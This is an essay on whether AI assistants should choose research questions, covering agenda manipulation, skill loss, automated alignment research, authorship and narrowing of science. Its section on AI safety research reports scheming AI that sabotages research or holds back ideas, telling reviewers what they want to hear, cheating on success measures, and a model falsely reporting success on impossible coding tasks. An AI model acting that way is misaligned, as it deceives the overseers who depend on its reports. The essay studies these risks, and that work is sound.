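AI can take over some of the reviewing. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. People eventually discover the bugs a reviewer misses, because something fails, but they may never find out that a reviewer discarded a good research direction.

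Anthropic also suggests that people who concentrate on setting directions and leave the other work to Claude can each steer far more work than before. They may steer more in total, but each project gets less of their attention. A researcher with a 40-hour week can spend 20 hours on each of two projects, but only two hours on each of twenty. Two hours may be plenty for a project that is going as planned, but too little for one where an agent has just found a problem with the labels.

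### A pivot that nobody chose

A series of approvals can lead to an outcome that none of the people approving wanted, even when they consider every proposal carefully. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four policies. Suppose the voters are three senior researchers who run the hospital project together, and the policies are four directions for it: finding out why the model fails at one hospital, studying the labels, measuring patients' response from scans instead, and writing software to read scans.

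| Researcher | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital | Software | Scans | Labels |
| B | Scans | Labels | Hospital | Software |
| C | Labels | Hospital | Software | Scans |

The project starts with the hospital. An assistant proposes studying the labels, and B and C outvote A. It then proposes scans as a better measure of response, and A and B outvote C. Finally, it proposes software to read the scans, and A and C outvote B. A majority approved each change, but all three researchers prefer the hospital to the software.

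Ali and colleagues credit Richard McKelvey with showing in 1976 that an agenda setter can exploit such cycles when voters don't think ahead. Later work found that voters who do think ahead are better protected if the setter must fix the order of proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues prove that this protection can disappear when the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. With three rounds in this example, the software wins even if everyone foresees what will happen. If the researchers reject the labels in the first round, they will end up with scans, which A and C like even less than software.

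An assistant that suggests one next step at a time can adapt its proposals in the same way. But the proof assumes that the proposer has a favourite outcome and that voting ends after a known number of rounds. Ali and colleagues note that the proposer had much less power in earlier models where voters could always reconsider. Researchers can usually reconsider, at least while they have funding.

A single researcher with consistent preferences can't get caught in this cycle, because if they prefer each new direction to the one before, they must also prefer the last to the first. But people who approve a next step often ask only whether it makes sense given the latest result. Suppose a researcher approves a series of steps that each keep 95 percent of the project's remaining relevance to the original question. After ten steps, about 60 percent of the relevance is left, and after twenty, about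 36 percent.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research* argues that small departures from what a researcher wants can compound while agents work alone. Open-ended research has no fixed signal that a project is off course, since a good approach sometimes loses ground before it makes progress. As the work branches, it also becomes harder to trace a problem to the decision that caused it. The argument is plausible, but the proposal includes no measurements of how often or how far projects drift.

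But drift often leads researchers to something better. A team that set out to explain one hospital's results and ended up improving the labels everywhere may be delighted, so we can't tell whether anything went wrong from how far the team has moved from its original question. It would be more useful to compare the original direction with the current one and ask which the team would choose now. A, B and C would all go back to the hospital question.

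### Losing the skill to judge

That comparison only helps if the researchers can still judge the two directions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose such abilities through "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, they and their employers have less reason to develop the skill. As fewer people can do the task well, handing it to AI becomes more attractive.

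Research may be especially vulnerable because people often learn to choose problems by working on problems that others chose. At Anthropic, by its own account, new employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced employees work out how to reach a given goal, and only the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude now does much of the work at the first two stages. If people need that experience to develop research taste, a laboratory could have excellent senior researchers today and nobody to replace them in fifteen years.

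The evidence for this is thin. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the mechanism but don't measure it. Kumar and colleagues' word-puzzle experiment found a loss of unaided skill, but it covered minutes of practice rather than years of research. An employee quoted by Anthropic hadn't written any code for about five months, which shows a change of habit but not necessarily a loss of skill.

People also give up skills without losing control. Calculators made mental arithmetic less important, but people still decided what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a calculator's user still has to work out when and how to apply the mathematics, whereas AI can increasingly do that too. Researchers who spend less time on execution may get more practice at choosing directions. But practice teaches most when people learn how their choices turned out and why. A researcher who reads only an agent's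 summary may learn that a lead failed without learning to recognise similar leads.

### When the research is about AI safety

A skewed agenda wastes time or delays a discovery in most fields, but in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, it could also hide the flaws the research is meant to find. If AI systems do much of this research, they may influence which weaknesses anyone looks for in their successors. Even excellent work on the chosen questions won't reveal a flaw that those questions don't cover.

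In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, because human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up if AI accelerates its own development. He distinguishes two reasons the resulting research could be misleading. An AI system that is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, might deliberately sabotage its work or hold back its best ideas. A system with no such aims might still produce poor but convincing work. It might tell reviewers what they want to hear, cheat on the measure of success, or produce something that nobody knows how to judge.

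A manager's ordinary review may catch an employee's honest mistakes, but it probably won't catch bugs the employee has deliberately hidden, so people need to check more carefully if an AI might be sabotaging the work. Carlsmith thinks it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, so poor but convincing work deserves attention as a separate problem.

How easily people can catch such work depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

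| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Whether a score improved | Making a model cheat less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out what makes a model cheat |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding which dangers to prepare for |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the top two rows. Scientists have a good record of judging experimental work, and AI safety researchers can run experiments at computer speed on systems whose insides they can examine. Once AI can do this research well, people could use it to run a huge number of experiments on how to check conceptual work. The Claude agents' project on supervising stronger models was an early step in this direction, and people could check it because it had a score.

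But Carlsmith counts setting an overall strategy and choosing between experimental projects as conceptual work. Setting the agenda is therefore the kind of work that people are worst at checking, even if they can check every experiment on the agenda.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, even about AI that isn't scheming. They list steering a body of research among the tasks that have no clear standards and that people judge with systematic errors. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory forced them to abandon the idea. Researchers can often correct such mistakes because they can keep testing. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

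Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe before the papers are considered, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe than if it isn't. If the papers are independent, they raise the odds of safety to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, leaving a 0.1 percent chance that the system is dangerous. If the shared theory means that all ten provide no more evidence than one would, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of danger is 33 percent.

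An eleventh paper that tested the theory might be worth more than the other ten, but somebody has to put it on the agenda. An AI system trained on the same theory might not propose it.

Training on human approval can also make mistakes harder to find. Reviewers penalise the errors they notice, so the ones that remain tend to be those they miss. Some current errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples on impossible coding tasks. They worry more about tasks that are harder to check. The post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that handing research over to AI might seem to go well at first and make people complacent.

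Carlsmith replies that AI companies need to solve similar problems to automate their other research, so they have strong commercial reasons to do it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that companies can ultimately judge their other research by objective results such as revenue, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a serious safety failure.

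### Judging directions without an answer key

Scalable oversight is the most developed attempt to help people judge such work. Its methods are meant to let people supervise AI work they could not fully check without help. One method is to break a hard question into easier ones. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which has the better case.

Suppose the hospital team is deciding whether to spend the next month on the labels. They could ask whether anyone has already done this, whether the old records still exist, how many patients the change affected, and whether the answer would matter more than finishing the original project. An assistant could answer the first three questions with evidence that people can check. The last would still be a matter of judgement, but the team would be better informed. In a debate, an AI system arguing against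 the work on the labels might settle the matter quickly by pointing out that only six patients' labels changed.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting up a question helps as long as people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. But they argue that existing methods don't account for the overlap between answers. If five encouraging answers all rely on the same incomplete hospital records, they may be little better than one.

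Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from a completed project and comparing how they continue it with what the human researchers did. This only partly tests how well agents choose directions, because the researchers know what happened in the direction they took but not what would have happened in the ones they rejected.

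To reduce how much research people have to read, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one agent condense a large body of work into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies, with a higher score for better predictions. But if nobody had studied the labels, even a perfect condensation would leave them out.

### People delegate to people too

The heads of large laboratories don't choose every experiment, and funders choose among proposals that other people wrote. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role in highly automated research to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. If a funder can steer research without following the details, perhaps a researcher with a hundred AI agents can too.

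Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think delegating to AI is different. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people control them directly, for instance by voting, and partly because these systems can't work without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't ignore all of them for long. If AI replaces their labour, people may still vote, but their votes may matter less and less. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because competition gives companies and governments a reason to rely less on people.

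Kulveit and colleagues mention that a similar argument could apply to research. A laboratory head needs willing students and technicians to do the work. A doctoral student who thinks a question is pointless can argue, leave, or spend a weekend testing something else. Agents that carry out any approved plan would remove this check, even though the head would still sign the same forms. This is still a prediction, and even at Anthropic, Claude led only about 26 percent of research and development in August 2026. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, laboratories might still need people's judgement.

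Funders also benefit from competition among the people who write proposals. Romer and Rosenthal's official is powerful because nobody else can put an alternative on the ballot. A funder receives applications from rival groups with different training and opinions, and an applicant who leaves out an important question may lose to one who includes it. A researcher who relies on one AI assistant lacks this protection, and adding a second may not help much if the two models share preferences. So the comparison with funders is most reassuring when researchers get proposals from independent sources, including other people.

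*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the idea that delegation is a loss. If AI systems are aligned, the people with formal power can ask them for honest warnings and change course. The systems may also make better decisions than people, in which case refusing to delegate could be a serious mistake. Because the change would be gradual, people would also have time to understand the problem and respond.

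This reply is strong in fields where people can see whether AI is serving them well. A hospital that gets better predictions from an agent's agenda has little reason to complain that its staff didn't think of it. The reply is weaker for AI safety research, because it depends on the systems being aligned, which is what researchers are trying to find out. Gradual change also gives people time to respond only if they notice it, and a researcher who sees three of 50 directions may not know that anything is missing.

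Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI representatives that act for individual people, but the follow-up post *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that these won't be enough, because companies and governments will have representatives too and can pay for more powerful ones. In research, a small university group might have an assistant that faithfully serves its interests, but a company's agents could still set the direction of the field before the group has chosen its question.

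## Who ought to decide which questions get asked?

Losing control of a research agenda is bad only if people should have had that control. Perhaps the person or AI system that makes the best choices should decide which questions to ask.

### Better by whose standard?

This argument from competence is most persuasive when lives are at stake. Suppose a treatment would save 1,000 people a year, and an AI system would have identified the question that leads to it two years before any researcher did. A rule that only people may choose questions would then lead to 2,000 more deaths. People also choose questions for reasons that benefit nobody else, such as what their equipment can measure or what will get them promoted.

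Nobody has shown that AI systems choose problems better than people do, although the best ones now beat experts at choosing experiments once someone has set the goal and decided how to score the results. Even if AI systems did choose better problems, that judgment would depend on a standard for what makes one problem better than another. A medical charity that can afford only one of two projects, for example, needs such a standard to choose between them.

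| | Common cancer | Rare childhood disease |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 60% |
| People helped if it succeeds | 10,000 | 200 |
| Extra years of life for each | 1 | 40 |
| Expected number of people helped | 3,000 | 120 |
| Expected extra years of life | 3,000 | 4,800 |

Even if an AI system predicted all these numbers exactly, that wouldn't settle which project to fund. The cancer project helps more people, but the childhood project adds more years of life. Choosing between them requires deciding whether to count people helped or years gained, and whether children should come first.

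Some disagreements about research directions, though, are about what would work rather than what matters. Among the AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study, different expectations of what would work caused about as many disagreements as different priorities did. A good enough forecaster could settle the disagreements about what would work. But these researchers all worked in one field, and a physicist and a cancer patient would probably differ much more about what matters.

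An AI system could also learn people's values and apply them. If the charity decided that a year of life counts the same whoever gets it, the system could rank a thousand proposals by that rule, probably more consistently than a committee. Competence therefore matters more once people have settled what they want. In the hospital case, the assistant's competence might justify letting it choose the next comparison, but it is a weak reason to let the assistant decide whether the laboratory should study drug response at all.

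Krenn and Champion (2026), writing for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, would give AI more room than this. They want to turn aims such as curiosity, surprise and interest into objectives that a computer can pursue and that aren't modelled on human ones. AutoDiscovery's measure of surprise is an early example, though the system's unguided run on breast cancer produced nothing clinically useful. A better measure might get better results, but somebody would still have to choose it, and patients might reasonably object to paying for research that is interesting only by a machine's standards.

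The essay *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* takes the opposite view, that discovery has no worth without human judgement. That seems too strong, since a cure works no matter who thought to look for it. More plausibly, the people who pay for research and live with its results should have a say in what it is for. This gives scientists no special right to choose, because their values are no more authoritative than a patient's.

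### Answering for the work

Someone has to answer for research when it goes wrong, and most journals have concluded that an AI system can't. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, several papers listed it as a co-author, and most publishers now forbid this. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) defends the ban even for agents that do nearly all the work.

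Resnik and colleagues argue that someone is morally responsible for an action only if they caused it, had a duty connected with it and are a moral agent, meaning a being that can understand a duty and be moved to act on it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it, though the parent who should have been watching may be. Resnik and colleagues think current AI agents are like the child, because there is too little evidence that these systems understand moral principles or care about them. They acknowledge that some philosophers use a less demanding standard for moral agency and that future systems might meet it.

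People who use such agents therefore have three duties, in their view: to oversee the agent, to disclose what it did, and to answer for the research after publication. Probably none of these duties requires a person to have chosen the research question. A doctoral student, for example, answers for the honesty of their data even if a supervisor chose the topic.

Choosing the question isn't enough to make someone an author. Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who chooses a project, assigns it to an agent and receives a finished paper two weeks later. The scientist revises and approves the paper, then has the agent submit it. They use this case to illustrate the "no eligible authors" problem, where no person has contributed enough to be an author and the AI system isn't allowed to be one. Their preferred solution is to involve people more from the beginning and at crucial decisions. Their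 second choice is to add human work at the end, such as auditing the data or repeating an experiment.

However, a researcher may have to answer for the choice of question as well as the accuracy of the results. Suppose an AI agent studies how to make a virus spread more easily and gets everything right. The accuracy would make matters worse, and people would want to know who allowed the project. To answer for that, someone must have understood the question and had a real chance to refuse it before the work began. They needn't have thought of it themselves. The argument from responsibility therefore supports having people decide which questions to pursue, but AI could still propose them.

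This arrangement may be unfair to the person who signs. Resnik and colleagues admit that researchers might not know every decision an autonomous agent made, and that we don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for staff misconduct. They would still hold researchers responsible for their agents, because otherwise nobody would be, and they consider it reckless to do research with AI without reviewing the output. But a researcher who approves forty experiments after they finish may be there mainly to take the blame.

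An organisation could answer for the work instead. Companies already pay for harm from products that no single employee designed. If an AI company accepted liability for its agents' research, accountability would be a much weaker reason to have an individual scientist approve each question. Resnik and colleagues would still want a person to be morally responsible, and they point out that the law has been slow to treat organisations like people in this area. American companies have had legal rights for more than 130 years, but patent law still doesn't recognise them as inventors.

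### Solving without understanding

A project can have a responsible author and a correct answer and still leave people understanding very little. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made this complaint about AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but hold that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the primary goal of conceptual understanding.

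Some describe famous problems as landmarks. When a person solved one, the solution was a sign of new insight, and other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies announce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians get the answers without the process that made them valuable. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding".

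The declaration criticises companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. People made that choice, so the criticism doesn't show that people should steer. Mathematicians had also encouraged everyone to care about those problems. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that AI had just solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians had singled out with a prize of $1 million each. An AI system told to look for the questions that would teach mathematicians the most might do more for understanding than a company looking for publicity.

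In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Levent Doğan, a mathematician at LMU in Munich, argues that universities reward the wrong thing too. Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but notes that departments count papers and citations. Doğan therefore finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what institutions reward.

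Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in the other response. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, is the work of many people and runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one mathematician to fully absorb. What counts as understanding has changed before, and Nguyen expects AI to change it again. Large numbers of machine proofs might help by forcing mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

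In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, objects to the declaration for a different reason. He says that some mathematicians want understanding mainly so that they can solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, including himself, that their attitude is wrong.

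But Gowers agrees that people learn from working on problems they don't solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which are 6 apart. He discovered that repeatedly taking gaps leads to a constant for any whole-number power. He didn't prove the theorem, but this work helped him understand polynomials much better when he studied them later.

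Gowers got this benefit by working on a question that Fermat had posed more than 300 years earlier. The medallists likewise say that they often give students problems to develop their skills. The argument from understanding is therefore mostly a reason for people to keep working on problems, and a weaker reason for them to choose the problems. A student would still get the benefit if an AI tutor chose a good problem and left them to solve it, but not if an assistant let them choose the problem and then printed the proof.

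The choice of question still matters to some extent, because research often begins with something a person can't make sense of. If the labels bother the hospital researcher, a study of the labels may change how they think, but a correct answer to a question that never bothered anyone may go unread. How much this matters depends on the field, since a patient who needs a working drug will care much less whether anyone finds the explanation satisfying.

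### A narrower range of questions

Some researchers worry that AI will lead scientists to ask fewer kinds of questions. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told the Korean journalist 정 that he fears research will one day go only in the directions language models suggest (*수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, 2026).

In an influential paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn of scientific monocultures, in which the methods and questions best suited to AI crowd out the rest. Scientists may not notice because they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth. They may also overestimate how well they understand a result, or assume that an AI tool is neutral when it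 isn't. As a result, they could understand less even as they produce more research.

The largest study of the subject seems to support them. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, and identified 310,957 (0.75 percent) that used AI.

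| Measure | AI compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until a junior scientist leads a project | 1.37 years shorter |
| Range of topics | 4.63% narrower |
| Engagement between follow-on papers | 22% lower |

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times for each field. The distance was typically 4.63 percent shorter for the AI papers. A single unusual paper can determine this distance, but the AI papers also clustered more on a second measure, of how evenly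 the papers were spread out.

The 4.63 percent figure compares equal numbers of AI papers and other papers. AI papers are still a tiny share of the total, so the figure doesn't mean that science as a whole covers that much less ground than before. It suggests what might happen if many more scientists worked the way the AI users do.

Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in four of those pairs, engagement is 4/45, or about 9 percent. A 22 percent reduction would leave about three such pairs. When the earlier paper used AI, the papers citing it were less likely to build on one another. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many groups work on one popular topic but take little notice of each other.

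The benefits to individual scientists are probably much smaller than the table suggests, because productive scientists may be more likely to take up AI. Hao and colleagues compared scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published about 10 percent more papers a year and received 24 percent more citations. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

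The dates matter even more for steering, because only about 12 percent of the papers appeared in 2023 or later. The most common AI methods were tools such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, which find patterns in data but don't propose questions. Hao and colleagues found similar results in the recent papers, but those results are less certain, and their method would miss a scientist who got a question from a chatbot and didn't mention it in the abstract.

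So the study mostly shows what happened when people chose the questions and used AI to answer them. They seem to have favored topics with plenty of data. The more often papers on a topic mentioned data, the more of them used AI, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 from 2023 on. Funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact had almost no relationship with AI use. If scientists crowd into data-rich topics because it helps their careers, keeping them in charge won't stop the narrowing. In its summary of the study, the University of Chicago Data Science Institute calls for incentives to work in areas with little data.

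There is little sign so far that language models have narrowed science as a whole. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science, variety had been falling since well before ChatGPT, as the field converged on subjects like deep learning. In health and life sciences, it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of that decline came from standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions that journals had begun to require. The data end in 2025, though, when few scientists had assistants that could run a project.

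The most direct evidence about AI proposals is less reassuring. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area, and stayed much closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work did. They also matched later human research less well. Because the ideas stayed so close to existing literature, this mismatch is unlikely to mean that the agents found useful questions people had neglected, as it otherwise might.

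Who should decide may depend on how developers train the models. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained to explore unfamiliar approaches before it settles on a proposal. The study scored how evenly the model's proposals covered seven research paradigms, with 1 meaning perfectly even coverage. Training raised the score from 0.74 to 0.94, equivalent to using about 6.6 of the seven paradigms instead of 5.2. The proposals became more varied, but a model could propose every kind of study and still ignore the diseases of poor countries.

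More capable AI might also lead scientists to ask bolder questions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Gans in which AI fills gaps between things that scientists already know. When AI can fill only small gaps, it makes familiar topics easier to work on, and scientists stick to them. When it can fill large gaps, scientists choose questions further from what is known. The models show that AI's effect could reverse as it improves, but not how capable it would have to be.

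Even an assistant that recommends only a few questions does limited harm if enough people ignore it. Suppose 100 research groups each choose one of 20 equally good questions. Some choose independently and at random, while the rest ask the same assistant, which always recommends the same three.

| Groups that choose independently | Questions that at least one group studies, on average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19.9 |
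| 50 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 9.8 |
| 0 | 3.0 |

If half of the groups follow the assistant, nearly every question still gets studied, although about 19 groups work on each recommended question and only two or three on each of the others. The range of questions collapses only when almost every group follows the assistant. Real scientists don't choose at random and already crowd into fashionable topics, so a good assistant could also widen the range by pointing some of them elsewhere. The argument from diversity therefore supports having many independent sources of questions, but they don't all have to be human.

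### Scientists, the public and a few companies

Someone with no right to choose the research questions might still choose a varied and useful set. Philosophers disagreed about who has that right long before AI could suggest questions.

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists should govern themselves. He compared them to people working together on a giant jigsaw puzzle, who do best when each watches the others and looks for the next piece that fits. If they all waited for instructions from one person, the group would achieve hardly more than that person could alone. Scientists likewise coordinate by reading one another's results, and Polanyi thought that directing them from the centre would bring progress almost to a halt.

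Philip Kitcher thought this left out everyone else. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he proposed an ideal called well-ordered science. Representatives of people with different needs and interests would hear from experts what various lines of research might achieve, listen to one another, and change their preferences as they learned. A research agenda is well ordered if it matches what they would then agree on. Kitcher meant this as a standard for judging the agenda we have. He didn't want to put research to a popular vote, because people who hadn't gone through this process might choose badly.

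Suppose most researchers get suggestions from assistants built on the models of three or four companies. For Polanyi, the danger would be that researchers stop judging for themselves which questions to pursue. If the assistants all tended to suggest similar questions, thousands of separate choices would look as if one person had made them, even if no company gave any orders.

But AI also weakens one of Polanyi's reasons for self-government, that no central authority could know enough. A model trained on most of the published literature can draw on more of it than any scientist can, and could show each scientist findings from distant fields. It would still lack what a technician at one hospital has noticed but never written down.

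Kitcher's standard raises a different problem, because the people affected by the research had no part in deciding which questions the models tend to suggest. A company might train a model to suggest projects that users accept quickly, or that need a lot of computing power, and patients would have no say in either. But scientists often fail this standard too. In the hospital case, no patients helped to decide that the laboratory would work on drug response. Kitcher's standard therefore does not automatically favour human researchers, and an assistant could help them come closer to meeting it by telling them what patients most want to know.

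A defender of the companies could add that businesses have always influenced research. Drug companies fund trials, and a new instrument draws scientists towards whatever it can measure. Researchers can also turn down an assistant's suggestion. But a funder usually publishes its priorities, so people can object to them. An assistant makes its suggestions privately, inside thousands of projects, and people outside the company may be unable to see that those suggestions lean in one direction.

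When scientists depend on an AI research assistant, its tendency to favour certain questions is harder to escape. A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) asks what would happen to publicly funded research if the company behind such an assistant raised its price several-fold, withdrew the version a scientist was using or went out of business. A new version might also favour different questions, which could shift a whole field slightly without any scientist deciding that it should.

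Scientists have begun to organise in response. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, has at least 2,100 signatures and the support of the International Mathematical Union, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Among other things, it asks that commercial uses of AI meet the standards expected of academic research, according to a University of Edinburgh summary.

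In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum (2026) call for regular forums where researchers, funders, governments and companies discuss what AI should do in science as well as what it can do. They report a survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 percent a year earlier, but only 27 percent felt they had enough training. They want scientists to lead these forums, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on biotechnology. Polanyi would probably approve of scientists leading, though Kitcher would want to know who represented patients.

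### Keeping autonomous AI out

Some scientists would rather AI systems didn't choose and pursue questions at all. Mohammad Hosseini (2026), one of Resnik's co-authors, argues in the newspaper commentary *Does science need autonomous AI?* that it doesn't. Usually a person checks what the AI has done. Hosseini would instead have AI check and strengthen research that people do, which he calls "AI in the loop".

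Hosseini challenges the main arguments for autonomy. He argues that faster discoveries improve health only if the research reflects human values, which people disagree about and can't easily turn into instructions. Claims of lower costs often leave out the people who must check the results. He also thinks we already know enough to act on climate change. He expects AI developers and whoever controls the computing infrastructure to benefit most from autonomy.

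His point about checking is strong, because agents already produce more than researchers can review. The point about climate change is weaker, because even a government that knows exactly what to do would benefit from cheaper batteries. A general ban would also cover searches that nobody could do by hand and whose results are easy to test. Even Hosseini and his co-authors allow that work such as screening molecules might become highly automated.

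Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more personal objection in a 2025 blog post, arguing that replacing people throughout the scientific process would take away an activity that gives many researchers' lives meaning. He told Undark (2026) that AI scientists made him uneasy because "this is what I do". The article reports that Sakana AI, which developed The AI Scientist, thinks such systems are unlikely to replace human scientists. Another developer, Autoscience, says it wants to make science more efficient and produce more of it.

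Researchers' enjoyment can't justify withholding a cure from people who need one, and taxpayers don't fund laboratories mainly to keep scientists happy. But Togelius's objection is stronger where nobody is waiting for the answer, as in much of mathematics. It also doesn't require a ban, because people can keep working on a question after a machine has answered it. Gowers leads a Cambridge group that has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for the project, but he still thinks it's worthwhile to find out how people prove them.

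## How can an assistant take initiative and still be redirected?

Many scientists already ask AI for research directions and then choose the question themselves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring a field, but when they were working out a specific question, they usually brought their own and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so other scientists may work differently. All three authors have ties to OpenAI.

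These scientists had also asked for the suggestions. When an assistant makes a suggestion unprompted, the researcher may not expect a change of course, so it matters more that they can see what the assistant plans to do and stop it.

### What scientists want to check and keep

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 American scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 asked them where they would welcome help from agents, what could go wrong and what safeguards they would need.

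Many participants liked the idea of handing over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. But they wanted to check more than the results. Several compared AI answers with the original publications, and participants worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 adds that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it accessed. This would also help researchers steer the agent, since they could ask for anything it had left out.

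Ai2 sorts the scientists' concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Privacy covers what the agent reads as well as secrecy about results. A correct analysis may still be unusable if the agent opened confidential files without the researcher's authorisation.

The scientists differed on how they wanted to use AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist declined to use it to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing. Ai2 suggests that what to automate depends on the person as well as the task. Automating a familiar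 procedure may save an experienced scientist time, but a trainee might benefit from doing it themselves.

Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of concern exist, but not how common they are. Ai2, which builds research agents itself, found the scientists through a network from earlier survey work and calls the study exploratory. The scientists were partly describing what they expected of future systems.

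*From Overload to Insights* (2026) describes a study of an agent that helps scientists analyse complex data. Participants who had worked with the agent were willing to rely on it when it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. Its written plans also made its reasoning easier to review. But people's willingness to rely on an agent doesn't show that its choices are good, and an agent can clearly explain a poor choice of direction.

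### What developers tell their models to do

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

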